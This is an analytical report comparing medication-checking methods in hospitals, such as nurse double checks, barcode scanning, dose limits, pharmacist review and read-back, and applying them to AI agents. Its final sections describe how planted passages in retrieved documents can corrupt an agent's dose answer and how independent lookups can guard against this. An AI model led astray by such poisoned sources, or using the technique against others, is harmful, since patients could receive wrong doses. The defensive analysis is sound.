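Most of these results lean towards double checking, but the methods were weak. The geriatric trial was the largest, and its difference was statistically significant. But its researchers counted errors from charts and incident reports and found two or three per 1,000 doses, while Koyama and colleagues put the usual rate at 20% to 25% of doses. Even allowing for different drugs and definitions, the trial probably missed most of the errors. An earlier review, *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012), noted that the clinical benefit was unclear.

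The insulin trial counted errors differently in its two groups. Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records of patients whose nurses had checked alone. People report fewer errors than a records search finds, so the comparison was biased in favour of double-checking. Even so, double-checking showed no significant benefit once the analysis accounted for repeated injections by the same nurse.

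The Australian policy change illustrates how little can be concluded from incident reports. Koyama and colleagues give four errors under double checking and five under single checking, but Alsulami and colleagues give the reverse.

Alsulami and colleagues also describe a Glasgow children's hospital where staff reported 195 medication errors over 65 months, 130 of which had got past a double check. Nobody can tell whether the checks helped without knowing how many doses had a double check and how many did not.

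The Finnish study used better methods. Observers watched nurses give medicines, and the researchers compared these observations with the patients' records. The odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses had checked. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so calmer shifts or more careful nurses could account for part of the difference.

ISMP disputed the review's conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, writing that all seven comparisons showed fewer errors with double checks. That overstates the evidence. The figures Koyama and colleagues report for the rural hospitals show the opposite, and the policy study's difference of one error is too small to mean anything. ISMP's stronger point is that weak studies are not evidence that double checks fail.

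The two sides even read the same experiment differently. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or midazolam, a sedative that needed only one. Each scenario contained a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Seven of the 21 insulin pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 midazolam pairs. ISMP counts this as a success for double checks. Koyama and colleagues class it as showing no significant association, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.90 to 27.74. The interval for the wrong vial runs from 1.0 to 408.5.

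Adding a second checker can't fully explain the dosing result, which is another reason to doubt it. Two people who each catch 9% of errors can catch at most 18% between them, even if they never catch the same one, but the insulin pairs caught 33%. Chance may have widened the gap, as it easily can when one group has only two successes. Koyama and colleagues also raise the possibility that the nurses were more alert when handling insulin than when handling midazolam. Having a partner did not always help, because in some pairs the second nurse hurried the first or falsely reassured a colleague who had rightly begun to worry.

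A small simulation at a British children's hospital came closer to the formula's prediction. Working alone, 21 nurses found 49 of 76 planted problems, or 64%. In pairs they found 37 of 42, or 88%. Two checkers working independently, each finding 64%, would together have found 87%.

### What happens on working wards

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a much larger observational study by her team at a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in 2016. The observers, who did not see the medication charts, recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the charts.

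The hospital's policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained at length how to do one. Nurses independently double-checked 36 of these doses (1.0%) and did a primed check for 92.5%. For the remaining 6.5%, the check was incomplete or missing.

For these medicines, double checking made no detectable difference. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The rates are high because the researchers counted every kind of administration error except wrong timing, however minor. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.21. This result is compatible with a useful reduction in errors, no effect, or a modest increase.

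The results were different for the 1,577 doses where a double check was optional. The 416 doses that nurses chose to double-check had lower odds of an error than the rest (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference was in dose errors, with 17.3 per 100 double-checked doses compared with 29.0 per 100 of the others.

Priming does not by itself explain why the mandatory checks failed, because only seven of the 416 optional checks were independent, yet optional checks were associated with fewer errors. A nurse who asks for help may have a particular doubt, which prompts the colleague to look harder. The difference may also have little to do with checking. Nurses were more likely to ask for an optional check when they were not multitasking, and they may make fewer mistakes then anyway. The optional group also consisted mostly of lower-risk medicines, such as creams, vitamins and oral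 antibiotics. Too few checks in either group were independent for the study to test whether independence helps.

According to Patient Safety Solutions, Konwinski and colleagues replaced mandatory double checks of high-risk medicines with single checks in a 24-bed children's intensive care unit at an American hospital. Nurses could still ask a colleague for a check when they had a question. The hospital had already run four projects on adherence to independent double checks without reducing medication events. Over 40 months, covering 37,968 doses and 4,417 patients, the researchers found no significant change in reported medication events, deaths or length of stay.

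That is reassuring about large increases in harm, but it is weaker evidence about errors. An error counts as an event only if staff notice and report it, and most errors are never reported. A second nurse is also a potential witness, so removing the check could reduce reporting even as errors rose. Patient Safety Solutions points out that the unit had barcode scanning and probably relied on computers for dose calculations, which left fewer errors for a second nurse to catch. A ward without these systems might fare worse if it dropped the check.

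### The 2026 simulation trial

Westbrook and her colleagues designed a trial, published in March 2026, to answer the question left open by the research on the Sydney wards. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations with two nurses in each. Both nurses gave sets of medicines under two conditions, single checking and independent double checking. For independent double checking, each nurse separately checked the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The researchers planted errors in the medicine sets and randomised both the sets and the order of the conditions. Across 1,160 doses, there were 640 opportunities to detect an error.

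Independent double checks found 77.7% of the errors (confidence interval 72.9% to 81.9%), and single checks found 66.3% (60.9% to 71.4%). After adjustment, double checks detected errors at 1.11 times the rate of single checks (1.01 to 1.21). The gain is real but would be negligible at the low end of that interval, and double checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

The average combines very different results for more and less experienced nurses. Nurses with at least five years of clinical experience found 63.2% of errors when working alone and 82.5% with independent double checks. Those with less than five years found 73.0% alone and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. The less experienced nurses outperformed the more experienced ones only when working alone.

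The joint-miss formula shows how far these results fall short of two unrelated checks. A lone nurse missed 33.7% of errors. If two nurses' misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.337² = 11.4%, and the pair would find 88.6%. The pairs actually missed 22.3%. Assuming that each nurse checked as well in a pair as alone,

ρ = (0.223 − 0.337²) ÷ (0.337 × 0.663) = 0.49

On that assumption, the pairs lost about half the gain a second person could have provided. The table shows the same calculation for each group, using the trial's unadjusted detection rates.

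| Nurses | Single check | Two unrelated checks would find | Double check found | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% | 0.49 |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% | 0.17 |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% | Above 1, which is impossible |

Experienced nurses came close to the ideal. Junior nurses missed more errors in pairs than alone, which should be impossible under the formula if both are equally good checkers, even if they always miss the same errors. Either this happened by chance or the nurses checked less well in pairs, in which case the calculation's assumption that they check as well together as alone is wrong.

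In the trial, early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If that ratio holds for the unadjusted rates, they detected 73% of errors when alone and about 58% when they knew a colleague would check after them.

This makes the overall figure of 0.49 hard to interpret. Two nurses whose misses were unrelated would also find 77.7% of the errors between them if each found only 52.8%. The total could therefore reflect errors that are hard for everyone to spot, nurses who look less carefully, or both. The cause matters because a hospital might restore lost effort through training or clearer responsibility, but a confusing label will keep misleading people until someone changes it.

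### Why people may check less carefully in pairs

Psychologists call the loss of individual effort in a group social loafing. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others do it with them. The effect tends to be larger when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when a partner is known to be good at the task. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but did not reduce their effort when the first reviewer was less reliable.

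The nursing trial's evidence of loafing was the number of errors people found, which can also fall for other reasons, such as the distraction of coordinating with a partner. Cymek measured effort more directly, in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them, and had to move a sharpening tool across each image to see anything. The software recorded how long they searched and how much of each image they uncovered.

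In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were working in pairs, with neither partner able to see the other's marks. Their computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined the results afterwards. Team members searched for as long as people working alone and covered as much of each image. Teams found 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for one person. Two people searching independently at the solo rate would together have found about 64%. Teams also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 across the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for one person.

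In a second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks, which made the second inspection a primed check. The second inspectors searched for significantly less time, found about as many targets as the first inspectors, and raised fewer false alarms. The teams still found more targets than people working alone.

These results are more favorable to double checking than the nursing trial's, and it isn't obvious why. Cymek's participants were strangers separated by partitions, who searched for letters, had no patient to care for, and did not know how good their partner was. A junior nurse who hands over to an experienced colleague may have good reason to expect them to catch any mistake. Hiding the first answer protects against confirmation bias, but it can't stop people from relaxing because they know another check will follow. That could matter for AI as well, since Cymek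 cites recent research suggesting that people may also make less effort when their partner is a robot.

Evidence from other industries is no more encouraging. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies from outside healthcare in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*. The review covered fields such as aviation and chemical processing and found no improvement in error detection with two people, according to *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026). In some of the aviation research, two people monitored an autopilot at the same time, which is a different task from repeating a colleague's calculation. In simulated chemical quality control, where one person checked after another, Cymek reports that teams did find more defects than individuals, even though second checkers who could see the earlier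 results made less effort.

### Should hospitals stop requiring double checks?

In May 2026 Westbrook called for an end to mandatory double checking. She argues that the practice spread without evidence, takes nurses away from more useful work and delays urgent medicines. She would let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile. Nurses in the simulation overwhelmingly said that independent double checks were not feasible on a busy ward, which is a serious objection to keeping the rule and insisting that nurses follow it properly.

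Her article nevertheless states some of the evidence more strongly than the studies support. Pairs of nurses caught more planted errors than nurses checking alone, 77.7% against 66.3%, but the article reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone", which would lead a reader to conclude that pairs caught fewer. The 10% presumably compares a nurse checking alone with one member of a pair. The article mentions the improvement among experienced nurses, but not the overall gain.

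She also writes that the Sydney observations confirmed the danger of confirmation bias. Mandatory checks there, nearly all of them primed, were not associated with fewer errors, but there were too few independent checks to show whether priming was the reason. The article also leaves out the lower error rate with optional checks. She describes the American intensive care study as finding no increase in errors, although it counted only reported events. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids*, which announces a programme led by Westbrook to replace double checking in ten Australian hospitals, states flatly that the practice does not improve the detection of errors, which is a fair summary of the results for mandatory checks on the Sydney wards but not of the trial.

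ISMP defends double checks, but only at the points where a mistake could do the most harm, giving intravenous insulin, heparin, opioids and chemotherapy as examples. It does not recommend them for all children or all high-alert medicines, and it would use barcode scanning where that works better. Koyama and colleagues had suggested that even an effective double check might prevent little harm, because only about 1% to 4% of administration errors injure anyone. ISMP replied that this average is a poor guide to the medicines it has in mind, because errors with them are far more dangerous.

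Westbrook and ISMP both want fewer routine checks and more thought about each one, but they disagree largely about who should decide when a check is needed. ISMP would have hospitals identify the dangerous steps in advance and require an independent check at those steps, while Westbrook would let the nurse at the bedside decide. The Sydney results give her proposal some support, since the checks that nurses chose to do were the ones associated with fewer errors.

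But relying on a nurse's judgement works only if the nurse suspects a problem, and a nurse who has misread a label or trusts a wrong weight has no reason to ask for help. A fixed rule applies whether or not anyone is worried. The checker would still need to go back to the patient or the original source, and no study described here has tested such a policy. On current evidence, double checking all routine medicines is hard to justify, and the case for a few carefully placed independent checks is reasonable but unproven.

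### What a larger trial would have to measure

English researchers are preparing for a more decisive trial. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year programme, begun in January 2025, to develop and test a safe single check. Fylan and colleagues' protocol covers the programme's feasibility study in six hospital services. Single checking will become the default in those services, but nurses will still be able to ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation. Observers will record between 360 and 1,080 doses in total, which is enough to test the methods but not to show whether single checking is as safe as double checking.

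The eventual trial would test whether ending double checks raises the error rate by more than an acceptable amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The English team will consult clinicians, patients and the public before setting the margin, which largely determines the size of the trial. If a fifth of doses contained an error and the margin were two percentage points, researchers would need to observe roughly 6,300 doses in each group for an 80% chance of a clear answer. In practice they would need more, because errors cluster by nurse and by ward.

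Harm is much harder to measure. If 2% of those errors injured a patient, there would be four injuries per 1,000 doses. Detecting a difference between four and three injuries per 1,000 would take about 55,000 doses in each group, many more than the American intensive care study included in total. A realistic trial would probably have to rate the potential severity of errors as well as count injuries.

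The trial should count errors by direct observation, whatever its size, because incident reports miss so many. Fylan and colleagues plan to compare what observers see with patients' medication charts. They will also record delays to urgent medicines and care that nurses had no time to give, because patients could be better off with a single check even if a few more errors get through.

Observers should note whether each double check was independent or primed, as the English protocol requires. The 2026 trial had no primed group, so it could not measure how much independence contributed. Ideally, researchers would assign nurses to single, primed and independent checks and record separately what each person found. They could then calculate ρ from how often checkers actually missed errors when working in pairs, without assuming that people work as hard together as alone. They should also classify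 each error by where it began. A wrong weight in the record and a slip in arithmetic can produce the same overdose, but a second nurse working from the same record has a good chance of catching the slip and little chance of catching the wrong weight.

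## Which kinds of check catch which kinds of error?

A check compares two things, and it can catch an error only if the error makes them differ. That explains much of the variation in hospital results. In one simulation, nurses found most wrong-patient errors once they had a checklist of exactly what to compare, but when reminded to stop and think, they found none of the inappropriate orders. Barcode scanning cut administration errors by about 40% in a large American study, but a scanner will confirm a drug that matches the order even if the order is wrong. Catching a wrong order requires information from outside the order, such as the patient's usual dose.

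### Ten nurses and two checklists

At a hospital in Toronto, one nurse programmed the portable pumps that deliver chemotherapy to outpatients, and a second nurse checked them using a checklist. Researchers watched 13 nurses at work for 30 hours, rewrote the checklist, and compared the two versions in a simulation published in 2010. Ten nurses each checked 14 pumps, seven with each version, while looking after their own patients, some played by actors who kept interrupting them.

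| Planted error | What the new list told the nurse to do | Found with old list | Found with new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | Copy each named value from the pump's screen | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong patient | Compare the name and record number on the armband with the label | 15% | 80% |
| Label differs from order | Check the label against the order | 45% | 60% |
| Inappropriate order | Stop and think about whether the order makes sense | 0% | 0% |

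Only the difference for wrong-patient errors was statistically significant. The old list had an instruction at the top of the form to check the label against the armband, but nurses routinely skipped it. The new list made this comparison a numbered item that they had to complete, so they had to go to the bedside. The whole check still took no longer, averaging 1 minute 55 seconds compared with 2 minutes 16 seconds before.

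The instruction for finding a mismatch between label and order was vaguer. It didn't name the details to compare, and nurses missed about half of the mismatches.

These percentages are based on small samples, with only 20 wrong-patient errors and 20 mismatches for each list. The published figures are also inconsistent. The nurses found 51 of 60 wrong pump settings with the old list, which is 85%, not 90%, and the counts for the four types add up to more than the stated totals. The rise from 3 to 16 wrong-patient errors found out of 20 is still large enough to take seriously.

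### Comparing and judging

The researchers explained the pattern by distinguishing mechanical comparison from judgement. A nurse who compares the flow rate on a label with the rate on a pump can see both numbers and only has to check whether they match. To recognise an inappropriate order, the nurse must compare the ordered dose with remembered knowledge of chemotherapy and with the patient's condition, neither of which is written on the form.

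The new list included a reminder of the "five rights" and a large stop sign to prompt this judgement. Nurses still found none of the 30 inappropriate orders. The researchers concluded that it may be unrealistic to expect people to work through mechanical steps and then switch to abstract thinking. They suggested making the judgement a separate task.

Nurses do notice wrong orders in other circumstances. In British hospitals, *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* found several cases in which nurses spotted an inaccurate prescription and gave what they thought was the right treatment without first getting the order changed. In one case the nurse was mistaken, because the prescription was unusual but correct. Judgement can therefore catch errors that matching cannot, but it can also raise false alarms, and nobody else has the chance to notice a false alarm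 if the nurse changes the treatment without telling anyone.

Some judgements can be turned into comparisons. A nurse who is asked "Does this weight seem right?" has to remember what toddlers weigh. The check could instead have the nurse find the child's age on the dosing label and see whether the recorded weight falls in the same row. The nurse would then be comparing two printed values, which would expose fault A.

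The new list was also meant to make the check independent, but it did not. Under the old procedure, the second nurse was supposed to copy the settings from the pump before looking at the prescription. The old list, however, began with the total dose and the duration, which appeared only on the label and the order, so nurses looked there first and knew what to expect when they turned to the pump. The researchers rearranged the first six items to follow the pump's screens, expecting nurses to catch more wrong settings, but saw no improvement.

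They realised afterwards that they had only moved the priming to a later step. A nurse now copied the pump's settings without knowing the prescription, but then had to compare the list with the order. Having just written the numbers down, the nurse could easily misread the order as matching them. Hiding the first answer during data collection doesn't help much if the person who makes the final comparison already expects a particular answer.

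Interruptions can cause errors in even a simple comparison. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports another chemotherapy simulation, in which 16 of 18 interrupted nurses made errors when verifying the volume in a syringe. With aids designed for that task, the number fell to 11 of 19, which is still more than half.

### What a barcode scan compares

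With barcode scanning, a computer does the mechanical comparison. A prescriber enters the order in the hospital's electronic system. At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's package. As *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* explains, the software compares both codes with the electronic prescription and alerts the nurse if they don't match. Some systems also scan the nurse's badge to record who gave the dose.

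In a hospital, scanning the wristband shows whose orders apply, and scanning the package code identifies the product. The scan should therefore catch fault B, in which the bottle holds a stronger liquid than the one ordered. But the code doesn't show how much liquid the nurse draws from the bottle. If the nurse drew 12 mL from the right bottle when the order was for 5.5 mL, the scan would still match.

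*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) reports on 14,041 doses that observers watched nurses give at an American teaching hospital, on wards that had the bar-code system and wards still waiting for it. Errors other than wrong timing fell from 11.5% of doses to 6.8%, a relative reduction of 41%. Potential adverse drug events fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Timing errors also became less common, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

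The researchers also reviewed 3,082 transcriptions, in which staff copy an order into the record that nurses work from. They found errors in 6.1% of those made without the new system and in none of those made with it. The hospital had introduced an electronic administration record along with the scanners, so presumably staff no longer had to copy orders by hand. Scanning can't explain the result because it happens after transcription. Similarly, having ordinary software instead of the language model copy a dose from the source into an agent's answer would prevent a misplaced decimal point, but it wouldn't correct a wrong number in the source.

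Scanning and electronic records were introduced together, so the study can't show how much of the fall in administration errors was due to scanning. The wards were not randomised either. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of ways to reduce administration errors in adults. One, an Australian study of electronic medication systems, found 4.2 fewer errors per 100 doses relative to comparison wards, most of them timing errors. Electronic records may therefore account for part of the improvement in the American study.

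A later study in the same review looked at barcode scanning in an American emergency department, where the error rate fell from 2.96% of 676 doses to 0.76% of 656, or from about 20 errors to five. The direction matches the earlier result, but there were too few errors to be certain of the size of the effect. Eze and colleagues pooled studies of what they call workflow technologies and found that the odds of an error were 38% lower than with usual care. That category also includes infusion pumps, dispensing cabinets and a dose calculator, so the figure does not isolate the effect of barcodes.

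Scanning can also help earlier, when a pharmacy dispenses the medicine. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* reports that dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% to 0.0035%. Wrong-drug errors fell by 57% and wrong-dose errors by 43%, as one would expect if a barcode identifies a product better than it measures an amount. The rates are less than a thousandth of those observers found on the wards. Dispensing is a different task, but the gap is so wide that the pharmacy probably recorded only some of its errors.

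Most of the evidence on barcode medication scanning comes from the United States, according to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, the plan for a study at three British hospital trusts. The researchers want to learn how scanning works in practice and whether it reduces errors. Scanning likely reduces errors in part by making nurses check who the patient is. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* cites a British study in which the share of patients whose identity was checked rose sharply.

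Nurses can also defeat the comparison. Eze and colleagues include a study, which they rated as low quality, of 5,793 doses in four Dutch hospitals. Observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of administrations, and the odds were 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the early morning. A workaround does not always lead to an error, but some remove the protection entirely. If a nurse sticks a copy of the patient's barcode on another object because it is easier to scan there, the computer confirms only that the medicine matches the sticker, even if the wrong patient is in the bed.

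Sometimes there is no scanner. Patient Safety Solutions describes a death at Vanderbilt, an American hospital, after a nurse mistakenly gave a patient a paralysing drug in an area with no barcode equipment.

### When the order itself is wrong

Scanning cannot catch errors like the mistaken insulin order described earlier, for 100 units instead of 10. The software worked as designed when it confirmed the dose, and a better scanner would have confirmed it too.

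The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes another patient who received the same overdose, 100 units of insulin instead of 10. This time the physician had ordered the right dose and the error came later, so anyone who compared the syringe with the order could have caught it. That check would not have caught the earlier error, because the order itself was wrong.

In a third case in the Advisory, a patient caught a wrong insulin order. When she heard that it was for 70 units twice a day, she said this was more than she usually took at home. Staff asked the physician, who had meant seven. Her memory of her usual dose did not come from the order, so the error could not have affected it.

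### Dose limits

A dose limit checks whether a number falls within a permitted range. Hospitals build such limits into prescribing software and into "smart" infusion pumps, which deliver medicine into a vein at a set rate. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains that the pump stores limits for each drug and ward. A nurse can override a soft limit after confirming the dose, but a hard limit can't be overridden.

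The feverish child shows what a limit can and can't do. Suppose that software rejects any single paracetamol dose above 20 mg/kg. It would stop the answer with a lost decimal point, since 1,760 mg is 149 mg/kg for this child. It would also stop the planted 25 mg/kg. But it would accept the 390 mg from fault A. The true figure is 33 mg/kg, well over the limit, but the software divides by the same wrong weight that produced the dose:

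390 mg ÷ 26 kg = 15 mg/kg

A dose limit also can't catch a dose that is wrong for the patient but would be right for someone else. An older sibling's 300 mg would pass, because the check would use the sibling's weight too.

Trbovich and colleagues tested pumps on different errors in a simulated ward with 24 nurses, and Eze and colleagues report the results. The table shows how often the nurses noticed and corrected each error.

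| Planted error | Traditional pump | Pump with dose limits | Pump with limits and barcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose beyond a hard limit | 38% | 75% | 79% |
| Wrong patient | 46% | 58% | 88% |
| Wrong drug | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Dose limits roughly doubled the correction of extreme doses, and adding a barcode scanner mostly helped with wrong-patient errors. A pump without a scanner has no information about what is in the bag, so it is unsurprising that it didn't help with wrong-drug errors. It is less clear why the pump with a scanner did no better on those errors.

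On real wards, few errors may be extreme enough for a limit to catch. The ECLIPSE protocol cites a survey by Husch and colleagues of infusions running at one American hospital, which found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong medicines. The researchers judged that a smart pump alone would have prevented only one of these errors, a patient getting 200 units of heparin an hour instead of 1,300. Most of the other wrong rates had nothing to do with programming the pump, or fell within the normal range. This was an expert judgement about 2003 pumps, not a trial, but the reasoning still holds for any limit that isn't connected to the patient's order.

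*Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* repeats a higher estimate, that limits alone can prevent 28% of intravenous errors. Its researchers suspect that smart pumps do somewhat better, because clearly displaying full drug names may also stop nurses from selecting a similar-sounding medicine.

When limits do work, they can prevent very dangerous errors. In a Mexican intensive care unit, also covered in the review by Eze and colleagues, pumps flagged 36,942 departures from the limits in 124,229 infusion programmes. The researchers classed 166 of the intercepted errors as significant and 83 of those as the most dangerous overdoses, about half of which involved insulin. People learn to ignore alerts when so few of them catch serious errors.

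Nurses used the unit's safety software for only about 70% of infusions. Such gaps can arise from an incomplete drug library as well as from neglect. In the newborn unit studied in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, 11% to 16% of infusions ran without limits, and nurses explained that the library lacked many of the fluids they used. The software can't catch a wrong dose of a fluid that isn't in its library. AHRQ PSNet's *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (2017) summarises a study in several hospitals that found at least one error in 60% of infusions given with smart pumps, though few patients were harmed.

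A pump connected to the electronic order can check the rate against the patient's own prescription instead of a range that applies to all patients. Eze and colleagues report that when three American hospitals connected their pumps this way, errors of all kinds fell from 114.6 to 96.5 per 100 infusions. Errors with high-risk medicines fell by about half, from 12.8 to 6.8 per 100. But a connected pump would still deliver a wrong order that was within the limits.

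Prescribing software is widely used, but evidence that it reduces errors is limited. The pooled result of two small trials favoured computerised prescribing over paper, with an odds ratio for errors of 0.74, but the confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.79. *Hospital-wide interventions for reducing or preventing in-hospital prescribing errors* (2025) notes that prescribing error rates have barely changed in ordinary practice, despite successful trials in high-risk patients.

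Newer tools calculate a dose instead of responding only when the prescriber exceeds a limit. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* (Feather, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes software that uses the reason for treatment to recommend a dose for the individual patient from a formulary, a hospital's reference list of medicines and doses. In an American emergency department, errors occurred in 13.9% of cases when staff used a simpler calculator for heparin infusions, compared with 23.3% when they did not. Staff were not randomly assigned to use the calculator, so those who chose it may have been more careful anyway. Both tools would prevent arithmetic errors, but neither would detect a wrongly entered weight.

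### Pharmacists and the patient's own history

A pharmacist can check an order against the patient's diagnosis, kidney function, other medicines and the usual dose. *Interventions for reducing medication errors in children in hospital*, a Cochrane review, found that adding a clinical pharmacist significantly reduced serious medication errors. The review included only seven studies across five kinds of intervention, so the result for pharmacists can't rest on many studies.

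A study at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, included in the review by Eze and colleagues, shows the value of one such comparison, between a patient's dose and kidney function. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a standard dose can be too high for a patient whose kidneys work poorly. On the study wards, 23.2% of doses of these drugs for such patients were excessive. The share fell to 17.3% when nurses gave feedback on the doses and to 16.8% when pharmacists did, while it rose slightly in the rest of the hospital. Feedback from the two professions worked about equally well, which suggests that the comparison mattered more than who made it.

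Medication reconciliation is a more systematic version of what the woman with the 70-unit order did. A pharmacist or nurse compares the hospital's orders with the medicines the patient was taking before and resolves any differences. In three studies with a total of 1,336 participants, patients had fewer adverse drug events with reconciliation than without it (odds ratio 0.38, 0.18 to 0.80). This is some of the strongest evidence for any check described here because it concerns harm to patients, not just errors.

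Reconciliation would also have caught the 100-unit insulin order if someone had done it before the injection, since the outpatient records held the correct dose. It depends on the records or the patient's memory being right, and it helps little when a medicine is new, because there is no usual dose to compare with, as for a child who has never taken paracetamol.

### Reading a spoken order back

In a read-back, the listener repeats a message and the speaker confirms or corrects it. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control. The speaker compares the repeated words with what they meant to say, so a read-back can catch a mishearing, such as "fifty" for "fifteen". If the speaker had the wrong number in mind, the repeated number will match it and the read-back will miss the error.

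*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) tested read-back on 822 calls in which laboratories phoned in urgent test results. The read-backs exposed 29 errors, or 3.5% of calls, and took 12.8 seconds each, which is about six minutes of staff time per error corrected. The calls reported test results rather than drug orders, but a misheard number is a similar problem in both.

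Read-back also seems to help people remember. In 88 simulated emergencies, anaesthetists who repeated a piece of information were about eight times as likely to know it afterwards as those who didn't respond, and those who acknowledged it without repeating it were about three times as likely. Those who repeated a detail may already have been paying more attention to it, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

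Direct evidence that read-backs prevent wrong doses is harder to find. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* found that 37 of 58 administration errors in one intensive care unit involved spoken orders, but without the error rate for written orders, this doesn't prove that spoken orders were riskier. Teams also don't always use read-backs. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, trauma teams used them to confirm 111 of 151 spoken medication orders.

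A read-back works best when the listener repeats the message in terms the speaker can recognise. If a child weighs 26 lb but is recorded as weighing 26 kg, a parent who hears "26 kg" may not notice the error, especially if they remember the number 26 from the scales. They would be much less likely to accept the recorded weight if it were read back as 57 lb.

### What an agent's designer can take from this

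None of these studies tested an AI agent, so any lesson for agents is an inference. The strongest inference is that a check detects an error only when the values it compares disagree. Before adding a check, a designer should therefore ask which values it will compare and whether the same fault could have produced both.

Telling a checker exactly what to compare probably also works better than telling it to be careful. The Toronto nurses improved when the checklist named the armband and the label. Farrow and colleagues similarly found that AI graders did best when a criterion named the exact fact to check. Yang and colleagues gave their agents instructions that named no particular value or source to compare, and most of the false search answers still got through.

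| Check | What it compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist with named items | Two written values, such as armband and label | Mismatches in the listed details | Anything not listed, or wrong in both places |
| General reminder to think | The order with the checker's own knowledge | None of the 30 inappropriate orders in the Toronto test | Whatever the checker doesn't already doubt |
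| Barcode scan | Wristband and package with the electronic order | Wrong patient, drug or product strength | A wrong order, or the wrong volume from the right bottle |
| Dose limit | A dose or rate with a permitted range | Extreme values, such as many tenfold errors | Plausible wrong doses, and limits calculated from a wrong weight |
| Pump connected to the order | The pump's setting with this patient's order | Programming slips, even within the normal range | A wrong order within the limits |
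| Pharmacist review | The order with the patient's condition and standard doses | Unsuitable drugs and doses | Wrong facts in the record, unless the pharmacist looks elsewhere |
| Medication reconciliation | The order with what the patient took before | Unintended changes, such as 100 units for 10 | Errors in the history, and doses of new medicines |
| Read-back | What the listener heard with what the speaker meant | Misheard names and numbers | The speaker's own mistake |

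## How can an agent check a dose against a source the corruption has not reached?

An agent can look up the drug facts again in an official reference, without using its first answer, and recalculate the dose with ordinary code. For the 26 lb child, this would catch a planted dose, a misplaced decimal point or an invented volume, but not the wrong weight in the health record or the old bottle in the cupboard, because no drug reference covers the child's weight or which bottle the family has. Several methods of protecting AI systems from false documents also work well in tests, but most need sound documents to outnumber false ones.

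### What two lookups can share

A second lookup adds protection only if a fault that corrupts the first can't also corrupt the second. A fault that corrupts both pushes ρ towards 1 in the joint-miss formula.

The most obvious thing two lookups can share is a page. An agent that searches again may simply open the same dosing chart.

Two different pages can also get a value from the same place, as American drug labels show. openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* and the FDA's Online Label Repository both describe their contents as the latest information that companies have submitted to the agency. The National Library of Medicine's *DailyMed Overview* describes the labels on DailyMed, the library's public label site, in much the same way. According to an older FDA guide, FDALabel, another official search tool, has the same database as DailyMed. An agent that found the same number on all four sites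 might have read a single company's submission four times.

A check is also weak if it uses the same search path as the original answer, because attackers write planted passages to rank highly for a particular question. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) reports that five such passages per question can make an attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Rewording the question helps little, because search software that matches by meaning treats a paraphrase as nearly the same query. An agent can avoid the ranking by fetching a record by the drug's identifier.

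Two lookups in unrelated sources can still share an error if both rely on the patient's record. In fault A, an agent could consult the Sydney guideline and then the Tylenol label, which are separate documents from different countries, and apply both to the same wrong weight of 26 kg.

Finally, two lookups can share the agent's working text, which contains everything it has read and written so far. If a planted dose of 25 mg/kg is already in that text, it can prime the second lookup, because the agent may search for "paracetamol 25 mg/kg child" and find pages that mention the figure.

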